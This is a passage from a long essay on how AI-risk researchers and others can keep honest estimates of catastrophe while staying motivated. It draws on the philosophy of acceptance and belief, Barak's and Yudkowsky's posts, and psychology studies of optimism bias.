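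Expected value also motivates some people much less than others. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post said she wouldn't accept a year of torture to make a good future very slightly more likely, and that she might have given up alignment research if she believed Yudkowsky's odds. Bensinger replied that he would accept a year of torture to create ten planets' worth of thriving civilisations, and put the reluctance down to how hard it is to imagine large quantities. People who share the commenter's values need some other reason to continue, and dignity could be one.

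### What MIRI has aimed at since

MIRI has changed its plans while keeping its grim credence. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) recalled this in its strategy update and expected to prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. Harlan (2024) explained in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about policy. In a forum comment, Yudkowsky summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", meaning that people should stop building advanced AI and make humans more intelligent first.

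In 2025 MIRI described its aims as warning people and preventing extinction. That February it published *The Problem*, a public introduction to AI as an extinction threat, on its website. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September, called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In 2026 MIRI's staff, including Soares and Aaron Scher, were still making the same case in public.

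## The view that one can act on a hopeful assumption and report honest odds

Someone facing poor odds can also keep her goal and her credence unchanged, and assume while she works that she will succeed. Like the hopeful researcher in Philip Pettit's account, she would still tell her funder that her method for detecting deception has a 10% chance of working. Philosophers call this kind of assumption "acceptance", and the proposal works only if people can accept a claim without coming to believe it.

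### Belief and acceptance

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in a 1989 article and a 1992 book. The book, as quoted in *Mind and Supermind*, defines accepting a claim as adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it. Someone who accepts a claim uses it as a premise when deciding what to do or think.

Cohen holds that we choose what we accept but not what we believe. Belief ranges from an inkling to certainty, while acceptance has no degrees, because a claim either is one of your premises or isn't. So a researcher with 10% credence that her method will work can accept that it will without raising that credence, by leaving it out of some of her reasoning.

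Cohen holds that people who accept some claims are committed to whatever they can see follows from them. So if the researcher accepts that her method will work, and can see that a working method needs no backup, she has to accept that she needs no backup. The risk is that an assumption she made to stay motivated could determine how she spends her budget.

Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, even when the claim matters in both. He distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence. In the same essay, later included in his collection *Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1999), he explains why people need more than beliefs to plan with. Because we have limited time and attention, and have to coordinate with other people and with our own later selves,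 we make partial plans and fill in the details later. Those details have to fit together.

One of Bratman's examples is a soldier in a war zone who doubts he will live through the day but assumes he will when he plans the day's fighting. If he planned around his probable death, he would have no plan for the afternoon. He could still reasonably write a farewell letter that morning, because he has accepted his survival only for planning.

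Heil (2023), in *Knowledge and acceptance*, uses the soldier to work out when such an assumption is permissible. He concludes that you may accept a claim for a purpose if and only if you know that relying on it serves that purpose best. In an example he takes from the philosopher Jie Gao, Mary has to calculate quickly how much fuel a lunar module needs. She uses Newton's laws because she knows that, although false, they are accurate enough for the job. Heil contrasts her with Erik, who hates difficult calculations and uses Newton's laws to design a particle collider, which needs general relativity. Erik is at fault because he didn't know that his results would be precise enough.

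By this standard, the researcher may assume that her method works when she designs its next version, since she can't design it otherwise, but she probably can't assume it when she divides up a year's budget. Morale can also be a legitimate purpose, because Heil allows for people's own interests, but she would have to know that the assumption is the best way to keep her morale up. Researchers rarely know what serves a long project best, so the condition may be too strict. Heil says philosophers who require something other than knowledge, such as justified belief, can adapt his argument, and a condition of that sort would still rule out Erik's shortcut.

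People also have to be able to reason from a claim they don't believe. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, points out that beliefs guide our thinking by default and without supervision. To accept something else, we have to stop a belief from having its usual effects and reason differently. Soter thinks we do this with the same mechanisms we use to control our responses to emotions, as when someone who is furious speaks calmly. Her example is a lawyer who accepts her client's innocence in the courtroom but not at brunch with friends.

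If Soter is right, the researcher can act on the hopeful assumption and still give her honest estimate of 10% when her funder asks. But the assumption probably takes some effort to maintain, so she may lose it when she is tired or discouraged, which is when she most needs it.

### Championing a theory without believing it

Scientists often go further than the lawyer and commit themselves to a doubtful theory for years. Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement*, describes an entomologist, Ellie, who studies the colourful Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use the colours to signal to one another. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely, but she takes up the signalling theory because few people are working on it. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts outright that it is true, though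 away from work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

Fleisher thinks Ellie is behaving as an excellent researcher should, and calls her attitude endorsement. Someone endorses a claim in a field of research only if:

1. she is disposed to assert it, or to express commitment to it in some other way;
2. she considers herself obliged to defend it;
3. she uses it as a premise in further reasoning;
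4. she shapes her research programme partly around it;
5. her commitment to it is resilient;
6. she doesn't know that it is false;
7. she aims to promote healthy inquiry by endorsing it.

The first five conditions apply only within that field, so Ellie can drop the theory at dinner. The fifth lets her keep endorsing it despite strong contrary evidence. Fleisher wants this because objections are sometimes misleading, and a theory won't get a fair hearing if its advocates give up at the first one. The sixth condition is weaker than the corresponding rule for belief. Fleisher takes it as obvious that we shouldn't believe something we think is more likely false than true, but he thinks we may endorse it.

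Fleisher also requires that a researcher's reasons for endorsing a theory promote inquiry in a way that meets the standards of her field. Ellie may endorse the signalling theory because it is neglected, but not because the laboratory that studies it is near a good sandwich shop, even if being well fed would make her a better scientist. Endorsing a method because it would make her less miserable looks a lot like endorsing it because of the sandwich shop. So a researcher can use Fleisher's account to justify working on an unlikely approach to alignment that others have neglected, but not to justify choosing it because it cheers her up.

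One worry about endorsement is that it is insincere. Fleisher (2019), in *Endorsement and assertion*, says researchers assert things for two purposes, to advocate a theory and to add to the information their field shares. In *A Defense of Endorsement* he argues that endorsers can be sincere because they aren't deceiving anyone. His argument is plausible at a conference, where everyone knows that colleagues champion theories they doubt. But an official who hears an alignment researcher say "this method detects deception" will probably take it as information. Fleisher thinks policymakers should generally defer to experts, but deferring is safe only if the experts say what they believe.

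Fleisher is less careful about this in another example. An atheist scientist can get money for valuable research only from a religious organisation that funds believers. Fleisher agrees that the scientist would be irrational to believe in God for the sake of the grant, but suggests that he might rationally endorse theism. Since the organisation wants to know what he believes, endorsing theism would win him the grant only if the reviewers mistook his endorsement for belief.

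### Barak's working hypothesis

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, recommends a hopeful assumption for daily life. He wrote *You will be OK* in December 2025, after a LessWrong post about turning 20 in the "probable pre-apocalypse" made him worry about the forum's young readers.

Barak thinks that if there is a probability *X* of doom that you can't influence, you should concentrate on the remaining 1 − *X*, where your choices matter. In his view, companies and societies should worry about doom unless *X* is close to 0, but individuals should spend most of their time not worrying about it unless *X* is close to 1. He applies this even to people like himself, whose job is partly to reduce *X*, because constant worry harms their health and their work. He notes that a generation of Americans and Russians lived with a real chance of nuclear war and went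 about their lives. Where people have some control, as with road accidents, he recommends taking sensible precautions, such as wearing a seatbelt, and then putting the danger out of mind.

So many readers objected to the title "You will be OK" that Barak added an explanation on 1 January 2026. He meant it partly as a prediction. He thinks the most likely outcome is that AI vastly improves the lives of the vast majority of people, on the scale of the improvement since pre-industrial times, and he expects many young LessWrong readers, probably most, to do very well if they look after their health and don't panic. He also meant it as a working hypothesis, because he thinks people should live from day to day as if they will be OK, although they may not be. He denied that he was calling for complacency, and said readers should hold governments and companies, including his own, responsible for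 preparing for the worst.

One commenter objected that the title of Barak's post, "You will be OK", is a claim of fact, while the post is mostly about how to live, which has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Another suggested "act like you will be OK". Barak conceded that a more accurate title would say that readers will most likely be OK and should in any case spend most of their time acting on that assumption, but he kept the shorter one. That is a poor choice for someone who wants to keep a prediction separate from a working hypothesis, because people who see only the title will take both as a guarantee.

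Another commenter objected that an outcome can deserve attention even if its probability is under 50%. People avoid smoking because of lung cancer, although most smokers don't die of it, and parents guard their children against much smaller risks. The commenter would ignore a bad outcome only if its probability were well below 1%. Barak replied that he had said much the same about seatbelts, and the commenter acknowledged missing this.

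So Barak's advice rests mainly on the claim that people can't affect the outcome, and much less on the claim that it will probably be good. But a risk you can't affect may still matter to your choices. Suppose a 25-year-old can put some money into a pension or spend it on a year of travel. The pension is worth 100 to her if she lives to collect it and nothing if she doesn't, and the travel is worth 80 either way. If she assumes she will be OK, she chooses the pension. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone before she retires, the pension is worth only 70 and she should travel, even though she can't change that chance. At 10%, the pension is worth 90, so she makes the right choice by assuming she will be OK.

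Barak's working hypothesis is safe to act on when the odds are fairly good, or when the best choice is the same whatever happens. Most daily choices, such as whether to clean one's teeth, are of the second kind and shouldn't depend on p(doom). For decisions such as pension saving, people need an honest estimate of the odds.

The advice is also less suited to people who can affect the outcome. In a parody in the comments, a crewman tells his captain that the ship has an 80% chance of hitting an iceberg. The captain answers that it is best to focus on the 20%, and the crewman protests that he might be able to do something about the 80%. Barak was writing about risks beyond a person's control, so his argument doesn't cover the captain. But alignment researchers are partly in the crewman's position. They can follow Barak's advice outside work, but they can't assume "we will be OK" when they choose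 what to test, because they run the tests in case it is false.

A similar problem arises for citizens. One reader said that people in a democracy jointly decide whether they will be OK, and described the post as a "call to quietism". Barak asked how, since he had told readers to hold governments and companies to account. But readers have to set aside the working hypothesis to do that, because nobody presses a company to prepare for a disaster while assuming it won't happen. Barak's phrase "most of your time" leaves room for this.

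The longest exchange was about jobs. A commenter who works at MIRI argued that young people were reacting to the uncertainty itself, which they couldn't hedge against because they couldn't afford to prepare for every possible economy. Barak replied that people's fates under AI would be highly correlated and that he didn't expect a permanent underclass. Later he agreed that he had addressed only part of what people worry about, and perhaps not the most important part. This disagreement matters because assuming that you will be fine does you little harm if everyone shares the same fate, but could lead you to neglect savings or training that would have helped if AI makes some people rich and others unemployable.

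Another commenter suspected that AI companies select very strongly for optimists, whether or not optimism is warranted. Someone else agreed, but thought this made it more notable that many well-informed people at the companies, including Barak, are deeply concerned. Barak answered the first commenter's worries about careers but did not address the selection effect. Elsewhere in the comments he said his prediction was his best estimate, based on his knowledge and experience.

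His sincerity doesn't settle the matter, because selection can distort a group's view even when every member is honest. Suppose five equally well-informed researchers put the risk at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, and only those with estimates below 25% are willing to work at an AI company. The median estimate is 20% for the whole group and 10% for the company's staff. Another reader pointed out that LessWrong has the opposite problem, because many people who have considered the risk and decided not to worry don't use the forum much.

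### Backing a project

Barak's working hypothesis is mostly about things that one person can't change, while Anna Salamon's 2024 post *Believing In*, which a commenter used to defend the line "I believe that we will win", is about things that people can change by committing to them. Salamon compares a prediction to a bet on an outcome that the belief doesn't affect, and believing in something to backing a Kickstarter project, where pledges help determine whether the project goes ahead. "I believe in this bakery" means roughly that I am putting resources into it and expect further investment to pay off.

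A prediction should not depend on what you want, but you should prefer to believe in good things, because believing in something is a choice about where to put your effort. Believing in something has a strength rather than a probability, so Salamon can say that Bob is investing deeply in the bakery he is launching, will probably persist through considerable hardship, and won't be too surprised if it fails. Doing it publicly also often helps. For example, people at a party are more likely to start dancing if they can see that enough others want to.

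Salamon's most detailed example is a difficult email that she "believes in" finishing in three hours. It will take that long if the printer works, nobody phones and she doesn't discover that she is confused about what she wants to say. Three hours is too short as a prediction, since many things could slow her down and almost nothing could speed her up, but it is a useful target because it helps her decide how long to spend looking for a word. She estimates that the email will take ten hours on average, and if she worked at that pace she would spend too long looking. But if a colleague asks when to expect the email, she should say ten hours.

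She also proposes a test for telling this attitude from deception, which is whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see the process that produced it. A chief executive who exaggerates a company's prospects to attract investors fails the test. One who explains how the business could work, and visibly tries to make it work that way, can pass. Similarly, a researcher who tells a student "I believe in this method" is being honest if the student would still join her after learning that she gives it a 10% chance. Barak's original title fails with any reader who was comforted by taking it as a guarantee, but his longer version passes.

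One LessWrong reviewer of the post thought that believing in something is just an ordinary prediction that effort will pay off, plus a public commitment. The reviewer called the email target a "semi-self-aware self-deception". This objection has some force, because a person who tells herself "three hours" often enough may start to expect it. Another reviewer, who uses the concept often, described a friend who can succeed at large projects and "has delusion on his side". If the friend is literally deluded, he has a false belief as well as a commitment.

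Salamon agrees that credence and motivation are hard to keep apart at first. She learned to do it by spending about 20 hours on difficult games, trying her hardest to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't. This was hard partly because she had experienced every missed target as a blow to her ego. She sees no reason in principle why teams couldn't learn to do the same, but she asks readers how well it has worked for them.

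### Whether the credence stays where it was

Salamon's report that she can keep the two apart is weak evidence, because someone whose credence had drifted might not notice. Experimental evidence is less favourable to the view. The economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied international debating competitions, whose organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. The two groups should therefore hold the same views on average unless the assignment itself changes them.

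In their 2022 paper on self-persuasion, Schwardmann and his colleagues found that debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they were assigned to argue, and that they became more confident in its position. The effect persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments with the other side. It also persisted when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger, which suggests that the debaters weren't just giving answers they knew to be wrong out of loyalty to their side. The effect was smaller than in similar laboratory experiments.

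Debaters are used to arguing for things they don't believe, and they know their side was chosen for them. If their beliefs still shift, Ellie's probably will too, because she has years to persuade herself and a reputation to protect. But debaters are trying to persuade an audience, whereas a soldier who only plans on the assumption that he will survive isn't arguing for it, so his credence may shift less. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about people who endorse theories in Fleisher's sense than about people who follow Barak's advice privately.

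Planning can change people's judgement as well. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a deliberative mindset, in which people weigh whether to do something, from an implemental mindset, in which they have decided and are working out how. In a 1989 study by Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney, people in the implemental mindset were more likely to overestimate their control over a light that came on regardless of what they did.

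Shelley Taylor and Gollwitzer followed this up in 1995 by asking some people to weigh up a personal decision they hadn't yet made, and others to plan how to carry out one they had already made. The planners then judged themselves more favourably relative to other people, and felt less vulnerable to misfortune, than those still deliberating.

A researcher who works on a hopeful assumption spends most of her time in the implemental mindset, so her judgement will probably become more optimistic. Since a short exercise was enough to produce the difference between the mindsets, she could perhaps recover some realism by deliberating again. But the participants were judging themselves and their own luck, and forecasts about a research project may not change by the same amount.

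### Keeping the two apart

These experiments suggest that people can hold an honest credence and a hopeful assumption together, but that the assumption tends to pull the credence towards it. A person who wants to hold both needs precautions that don't depend on her noticing this drift.

Someone who plans to act on a hopeful assumption can start by writing down her credence in it, with her reasons, before she commits. She shouldn't rely on remembering it later. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of various events on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they later asked the students to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they thought had happened.

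A written figure also lets her check a later one. If she wrote 10% in March and says 35% in September, her odds have risen from 1:9 to about 1:2, nearly a fivefold increase. If each good experiment doubles the odds, as in the earlier example, she should be able to name two or three good results with no bad ones offsetting them. If she can't, the assumption has probably influenced her estimate.

She can also limit the assumption to a stated purpose. If she says "We assume the method works when we choose this quarter's experiments," her team knows when to stop assuming it, and the assumption stays out of the decision about a backup. Heil's condition already requires a purpose, and Cohen's point about consequences shows what can go wrong without one. But the support for this safeguard is mainly philosophical. The debaters had a clear purpose and a fixed finishing time, and their beliefs still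 shifted. A stated purpose may therefore keep the assumption out of her other decisions without preventing it from changing her credence. Someone who follows Barak's advice can use the same rule by going back to the honest odds for large decisions, such as the pension.

The third precaution is to set dates for reviewing the assumption, as a hopeful researcher should for her project. Until the next date, she can act on the assumption without worrying that she will never reconsider it. The mindset experiments suggest that she should use the review to decide whether to continue, listing reasons for and against. If she plans the next six months instead, she will stay in the mindset she needs to leave.

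It helps someone acting on a hopeful assumption to decide beforehand what result would make them stop. In a 1992 laboratory study, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people were less likely to keep investing in a losing course of action if they had set a minimum target in advance.

Finally, she can let people outside the project make any forecast that others will rely on. The best argument for this is the debating study, in which larger rewards for accuracy didn't remove the debaters' bias. Urging the researcher to be more careful probably won't remove hers either. Outsiders make mistakes too. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, while observers, who made more use of past experience, overestimated how long other people's would take. A funder who sees both the researcher's forecast and an outsider's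 at least knows that the truth may lie between them.

The outsiders must not have gone through the same selection for optimism as the researcher, which a colleague from another team at the same AI company may have done. The outsiders also depend on her for their evidence, so she should give them the complete log of her experiments, including the ones she abandoned.

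## Whether optimism can be chosen

A researcher who acts on a hopeful assumption has to guard against coming to believe it. But when she is discouraged, she may wish she could simply decide to be optimistic. Most philosophers think nobody can do this, though they disagree about why.

### Williams on deciding to believe

Bernard Williams compared believing with blushing in his 1973 essay "Deciding to Believe". If nobody can blush just by willing it, that is a fact about how human bodies happen to work, and we can imagine people who are built differently. Williams thought that no such change would let anyone believe at will. Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, quotes his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

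1. To believe a claim is to take it to be true.
2. If I could believe at will, I could acquire a belief whether or not it was true.
3. If I knew I had acquired it that way, I couldn't regard it as something I took to be true, so I couldn't regard it as a belief.
4. So I could never know that I had acquired any of my beliefs at will.
5. But if I had the ability, I would have to know that I had it.
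6. Therefore I can't believe at will.

The same reasoning seems to apply to credences. Suppose a researcher gives her method a 10% chance of working and decides to raise her credence to 60% because she is miserable. As long as she remembers why she picked 60%, she can't regard it as her estimate.

Jonathan Bennett agreed with Williams that we can't believe at will, but thought Williams's argument failed to show it. He imagined a community called Credam, whose members occasionally will themselves to believe something because it would be good to believe it. A Credamite who does this forgets it immediately. He can do it only with claims for which he already saw some evidence, and if somebody later tells him what he did, he either rejects the story or loses the belief. He still knows that he has the ability, much as you can know that you sometimes forget appointments without knowing which ones.

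In *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, Roeber challenges the conclusion itself. He sees no reason why a person couldn't believe a claim at will in what he calls equipollent cases, which are roughly those where her evidence permits her either to believe the claim or to withhold belief. If he is right, a researcher with good but inconclusive results could choose to believe that her method works. She couldn't choose to believe this if her evidence gave the method only a 10% chance of working, because that evidence wouldn't permit the belief.

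Hieronymi thinks that even the Credamites don't believe at will. They make themselves believe, which they find as easy as raising an arm. She compares them to someone with the godlike power to make soup by deciding to. The soup would still be the product of an action rather than an action itself, and a belief is never an action either. To believe something is to have settled whether it is true, and reasons for thinking the belief worth having bear on a different question.

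Everyone in this debate agrees that we can sometimes make ourselves believe things. In an example Hieronymi takes from Richard Feldman, you can make yourself believe that your office lights are on by switching them on. The equivalent for AI would be to lower the risk and then believe the evidence that it has fallen. This is a legitimate way to become more optimistic, but it takes much longer than flipping a switch.

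### How much control people have

In 1988 William Alston asked whether people have enough control over their beliefs to have duties about them. He distinguished four kinds of control:

| Kind of control | Example | Over beliefs, according to Alston |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Raising an arm | None |
| Immediate, by doing something else | Opening a door by turning the handle | None |
| Long-range | Repainting a house over several weeks | Occasional and unreliable at best |
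| Indirect influence | Affecting one's blood pressure through diet | Common |

Alston asked his readers to try, right then, to believe that the United States was still a British colony, and doubted that any amount of money would help them do it. He also considered a general who must act on incomplete reports of the enemy's position. Alston thought the general was only choosing an assumption to plan on, as Bratman's soldier does when he plans his afternoon, though he seems to be choosing what to believe.

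In *How We Choose Our Beliefs*, Salmieri and Bayer (2013) argue that Alston is wrong to assume that choosing a belief requires assenting to a specific claim. For example, someone might choose to believe whatever a careful count of the votes shows, before she knows the result. But this kind of choice doesn't help someone who wants to be optimistic, because she has already picked the result she wants.

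### Answering for beliefs we didn't choose

Alston concluded that since we can't believe at will, we can't have duties to believe one thing and not another, though we may have duties about the ways we influence our beliefs. This is a problem for Clifford, who blamed the shipowner for what he believed. (Clifford could answer that the man was guilty of stifling his doubts, which was something he did.)

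Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, instead argues that we can be responsible for things that aren't voluntary. If you believe that the butler did it, other people can fairly ask you for reasons that bear on his guilt. You may have none, just as you may have no money when someone asks how much is in your pocket, but the question is fair even if you never chose the belief. Beliefs also show how a person sees the world and other people, so we can call a belief spiteful or generous as well as unreasonable.

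If an official asks a researcher why she puts the risk at 5%, neither "I can't help it" nor "it keeps me working" justifies her estimate. If she came to believe it by avoiding bad news, she is responsible for that too, as people are for other results of their habits.

### Beliefs that come true because someone holds them

Rik Peels argued in a 2015 paper, "Believing at Will Is Possible", that you can sometimes choose a belief when its truth depends on whether you hold it. Suppose you know that an eccentric with a reliable brain scanner will pay you $10 tomorrow if, and only if, you now believe that she will. If you believe she will pay, you will be right, and if you don't, you won't have missed a truth. The evidence doesn't favour either option until you make up your mind, so you can decide to believe she will pay in order to get the $10. You can also remember how you acquired the belief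 and still regard it as true, which removes Williams's obstacle.

Hieronymi grants that in unusual cases a reason to think a belief is worth having can also help show that it is true. She doesn't count this as believing at will, because the person is still settling in the ordinary way whether the claim is true. Whatever we call it, the person can reason from the benefit to the belief without deceiving herself.

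One researcher's belief that humanity will survive hardly affects whether it does, so in choosing that belief she would knowingly choose one that could easily be false. A large group's shared belief can affect the outcome. A bank may survive if all its depositors believe it will and fail if they don't, but one depositor can't save it by deciding that it is sound. He needs evidence about what the others believe.

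### Company, attention and when to stop looking

Pascal knew that his wager wouldn't make anyone believe in God on the spot. He advised unbelievers to follow converts who had begun by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. Alston calls this indirect influence, and a researcher who picks optimistic colleagues is using it too. But she can't control how far it moves her. If she wants to bring her p(doom) down from 60% to 40%, she may end up at 5%, and by then she will think the evidence led her there.

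She can also choose when to stop gathering evidence. In a 1992 study by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, students dipped a paper strip in their saliva to test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Students who had been told this meant they were ill took longer to decide the test was finished, and were more likely to repeat it, than students who had been told it meant they were healthy.

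Testing again does no harm if you count every result. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example, who starts with a 20% credence that her method is sound, gets an unfavorable result and then a favorable one. If she counts both, her credence should be about 22%. If she dismisses the first as a faulty run, it will be 33%. She can prevent this by deciding beforehand what would make a run faulty and applying the same rule to favorable results.

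### Keeping false beliefs in compartments

Nate Soares went further in his 2014 essay *Dark Arts of Rationality*, written before he became head of MIRI. He argued that since people don't directly control their motivation, it can help to cultivate beliefs they know to be false, as long as they keep those beliefs in separate mental compartments. For example, he thought it moderately likely that he could eventually understand any idea another human had understood, but when a technical subject overwhelmed him, he entered a compartment where he was certain of it. In another, he believed his willpower never ran out, which he found more effective than believing it hadn't run out yet.

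Soares also described a more drastic technique, which he didn't recommend to others. He had convinced his intuitions that hostile AI would arrive within about 15 years, although his considered view was that the time should be measured in decades and that other outcomes were possible. He did this to help himself specialise. If a problem deserves 30% of the world's effort, it is better for 30% of researchers to work on it full time than for all of them to give it 30% of their week. But someone who feels that it is only 30% of what matters will keep drifting to other problems. He warned that the technique could cause guilt and intense stress. His false belief was pessimistic, so people who want to deceive themselves into working harder needn't choose optimism.

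Soares said he never fully believed what was in the compartments and only acted as if he did. In Cohen's terms this is closer to acceptance than belief, so Williams's argument doesn't rule it out. The 15-year deadline is harder to classify, because Soares expected such intuitions to control his behaviour whenever he wasn't paying attention, as beliefs do.

The main objection is that beliefs kept in a compartment spread to the rest of a person's thinking. A commenter on the essay quoted the novelist Patrick Rothfuss's line that we all become what we pretend to be, and the debaters whose views drifted towards their assigned side are some evidence of this. Another commenter suggested using the false beliefs only while wearing a silly hat or an amulet, as a reminder of when to stop. Soares told readers to audit their compartments regularly, but the compartments may make that harder. In her 2010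 post *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, Anna Salamon points out that people already fail to update related beliefs when they get new evidence, and that they have some tendency to shield rewarding beliefs from evidence that threatens them. People who build compartments on purpose are practising a habit they probably already have too much of.

Soares may also have misjudged which of his beliefs were false. The theory that willpower runs out with use was widely accepted in 2014, but two years later 23 laboratories tried to replicate the effect and found almost none. In a note now at the top of the essay, Soares disclaims the essay and writes that people can get all the same benefits without compromising their beliefs at all.

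### Beliefs that desire moves without any choice

People may not need to choose optimism if their minds already lean that way. In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked people to estimate their chances of suffering 80 kinds of misfortune, such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery. After each estimate they showed the person how often that misfortune happens to people in similar circumstances, and later asked for a new estimate. Participants changed their estimates more when the rate they were shown was lower than their estimate than when it was higher.

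A team led by the psychologist Punit Shah argued in 2016 that this pattern is a statistical artefact. To illustrate one of the problems, suppose Ana puts her own risk of burglary at 30% and the average person's at 40%, because she has good locks. She then learns that the average is 35%. Sharot's method would count this as bad news, since 35% is above her estimate for herself. But the average is lower than she thought, so she should lower her own estimate too, to about 26%. This response is rational, but the method would treat her as ignoring bad news. Later studies avoid this error by asking people to guess the average first, but Shah's team thought that every existing test had serious weaknesses. The team found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of its own.

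Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias had survived three further tests. In 2022, Jason Burton and colleagues, including members of Shah's team, ran the task on 300 people using neutral events. They still found lopsided updating in some analyses, even though there was no good news to favour. The method can therefore produce the pattern without any optimism, which makes the original result hard to rely on.

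Economists avoid some of these problems by giving people signals of known accuracy, which lets the researchers calculate what a rational person would conclude. Alexander Coutts did this in 2019 and found that people updated in much the same way whether or not the news mattered to them. In a 2022 study by Christoph Drobner, participants took an IQ test and then received imperfect signals about their scores. Those who expected to learn the truth soon weighed good and bad signals about equally, while those who didn't expect to learn it gave more weight to the good ones.

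If Drobner's result holds for other topics, forecasts of AI catastrophe are prone to optimistic bias, because nobody expects to find out soon whether they were right. A forecaster could reduce this bias a little by also predicting things she can check within months. But participants in his study were judging their own intelligence, which people have special reasons to overrate. The evidence as a whole doesn't justify assuming that every forecaster is too hopeful and raising their p(doom) by a standard amount.

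### Deciding how to behave

People have much more choice about how they respond to a forecast than about whether they believe it. Yudkowsky's *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025) explains how he copes with expecting the world to end, and none of his methods involves a more hopeful forecast. He dislikes the cliché of a character driven mad by impending doom, so he declines to play that part. He also tries not to make the end of the world a story about himself, and he decides to stay sane.

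He illustrates the decision with a trick for getting out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few moments, then lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan because he uses it to control what he does. He isn't trying to convince himself that he is more likely to get up than his record suggests, which would breach what he calls the "epistemic-instrumental firewall" between questions of fact and the consequences of believing things. For the same reason, he won't say that he decided not to expect to go insane. He has only stopped telling himself that he will react dramatically to bad news.

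This fits Hieronymi's distinction between the right and wrong kinds of reason. A person decides whether to get up, or whether to shout at her colleagues after a frightening announcement, by considering whether it is worth doing, so the benefits are the right kind of reason. But she can't settle whether humanity will survive by considering the benefits of optimism.

Yudkowsky doubts that many people can copy his methods, and he allows for cases where they wouldn't work. A hot stove hurts whether or not a person expects it to, and someone with a neurotransmitter problem may need medication. His claim that many breakdowns happen partly because people expect them is plausible, but his only evidence is his own experience. A person who has broken down under stress before can decide to stay calm and still arrange for a friend to check on her, because her past breakdowns are evidence that it could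 happen again.

A commenter raised a different difficulty, that people may not know how to respond sanely to the end of the world because it is so unlike anything they have faced. Yudkowsky answered with a base plan, "Stay still, die quietly", which he said is better than going crazy and which people can replace as soon as they think of something better. Another commenter replied that staying sane also requires taking in new information, and that contempt for other people's questions can be a way of avoiding it. This is a fair warning about composure in general, because a researcher who prides herself on never being alarmed may be slow to notice that she should change her plans.

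*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes a letter that the author's wife wrote to their infant daughter. She didn't know whether they could offer the girl a good world, or one that would last much longer. She hoped they could give her a good childhood, and promised at least a house filled with love.

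## Whether optimism improves persistence and performance

A discouraged researcher who became more optimistic wouldn't necessarily do better research. She might persist longer without working any better, or persist with a project she should have dropped. The founder who stops calling dentists after three refusals needs persistence, but if no dentist wants her software, another hundred calls will only use up her savings. Psychologists have mostly studied how long people persist and how well they perform. Studies of inventors and entrepreneurs provide more evidence on whether optimists persist in the right projects.

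### The dispute over positive illusions

Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued that most mentally healthy people don't have an accurate view of reality, though psychologists had long regarded one as a mark of mental health. They reviewed evidence that people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and expect too much of the future. For example, people feel they have more control over dice if they throw the dice themselves. People with low self-esteem or moderate depression tended to have more balanced views of themselves. Taylor and Brown concluded that the illusions seem to help people be happy, care about others and do productive and creative work.

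Much of this evidence shows only that illusions are common, not whether they help. If 80% of drivers think they are better than the median driver, at least 30% of drivers are wrong, but we don't know which ones, so we can't check whether they are happier or more productive than the rest.

Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health*, re-examined the logic and studies behind the claim that positive illusions foster mental health and judged it unproven. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, answered that their critics had focused on three pages about how common the illusions are, and that the next section made the case for their benefits. Block and Colvin (1994) replied that the two interpretations could not be reconciled and urged readers to decide for themselves.

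Later studies measured each person's illusions separately. Taylor et al. (2003) used several measures of self-enhancement (seeing oneself too favourably) and several judges of mental health, and found that self-enhancers did better on multiple indicators. A post on the blog Replication Index objects that most of the research relies on self-ratings. Someone who answers every question about herself favourably will look both self-enhancing and happy.

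The largest review so far is a 2019 meta-analysis by Michael Dufner and colleagues, covering 299 samples and about 127,000 people. Self-enhancers reported more life satisfaction and less depression, and self-enhancement also predicted later wellbeing. The link to better relationships was less clear. Self-enhancers made a good first impression, but people who had known them longer didn't value them more highly than they valued other people.

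The claim that optimism improves wellbeing has held up fairly well, although much of the evidence is self-reported. There is less evidence that optimism improves productive work. In a 2001 study by Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer, students who began university with an inflated view of their academic ability got no better grades and were no more likely to graduate.

Baumeister (1989) suggested that people do best if they see things as slightly better than they are. They would get most of the good mood that optimism brings and run little risk of acting on false assumptions. A forecaster would find this advice hard to follow, because she would have to know the true odds to overshoot them by the right amount.

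### Making people optimistic at random

Optimistic people often do well, but they may be optimistic because they are good at what they do. Testing whether optimism itself helps requires randomly choosing some people to be made more optimistic than others. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) did this in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, and also asked other people to predict the results.

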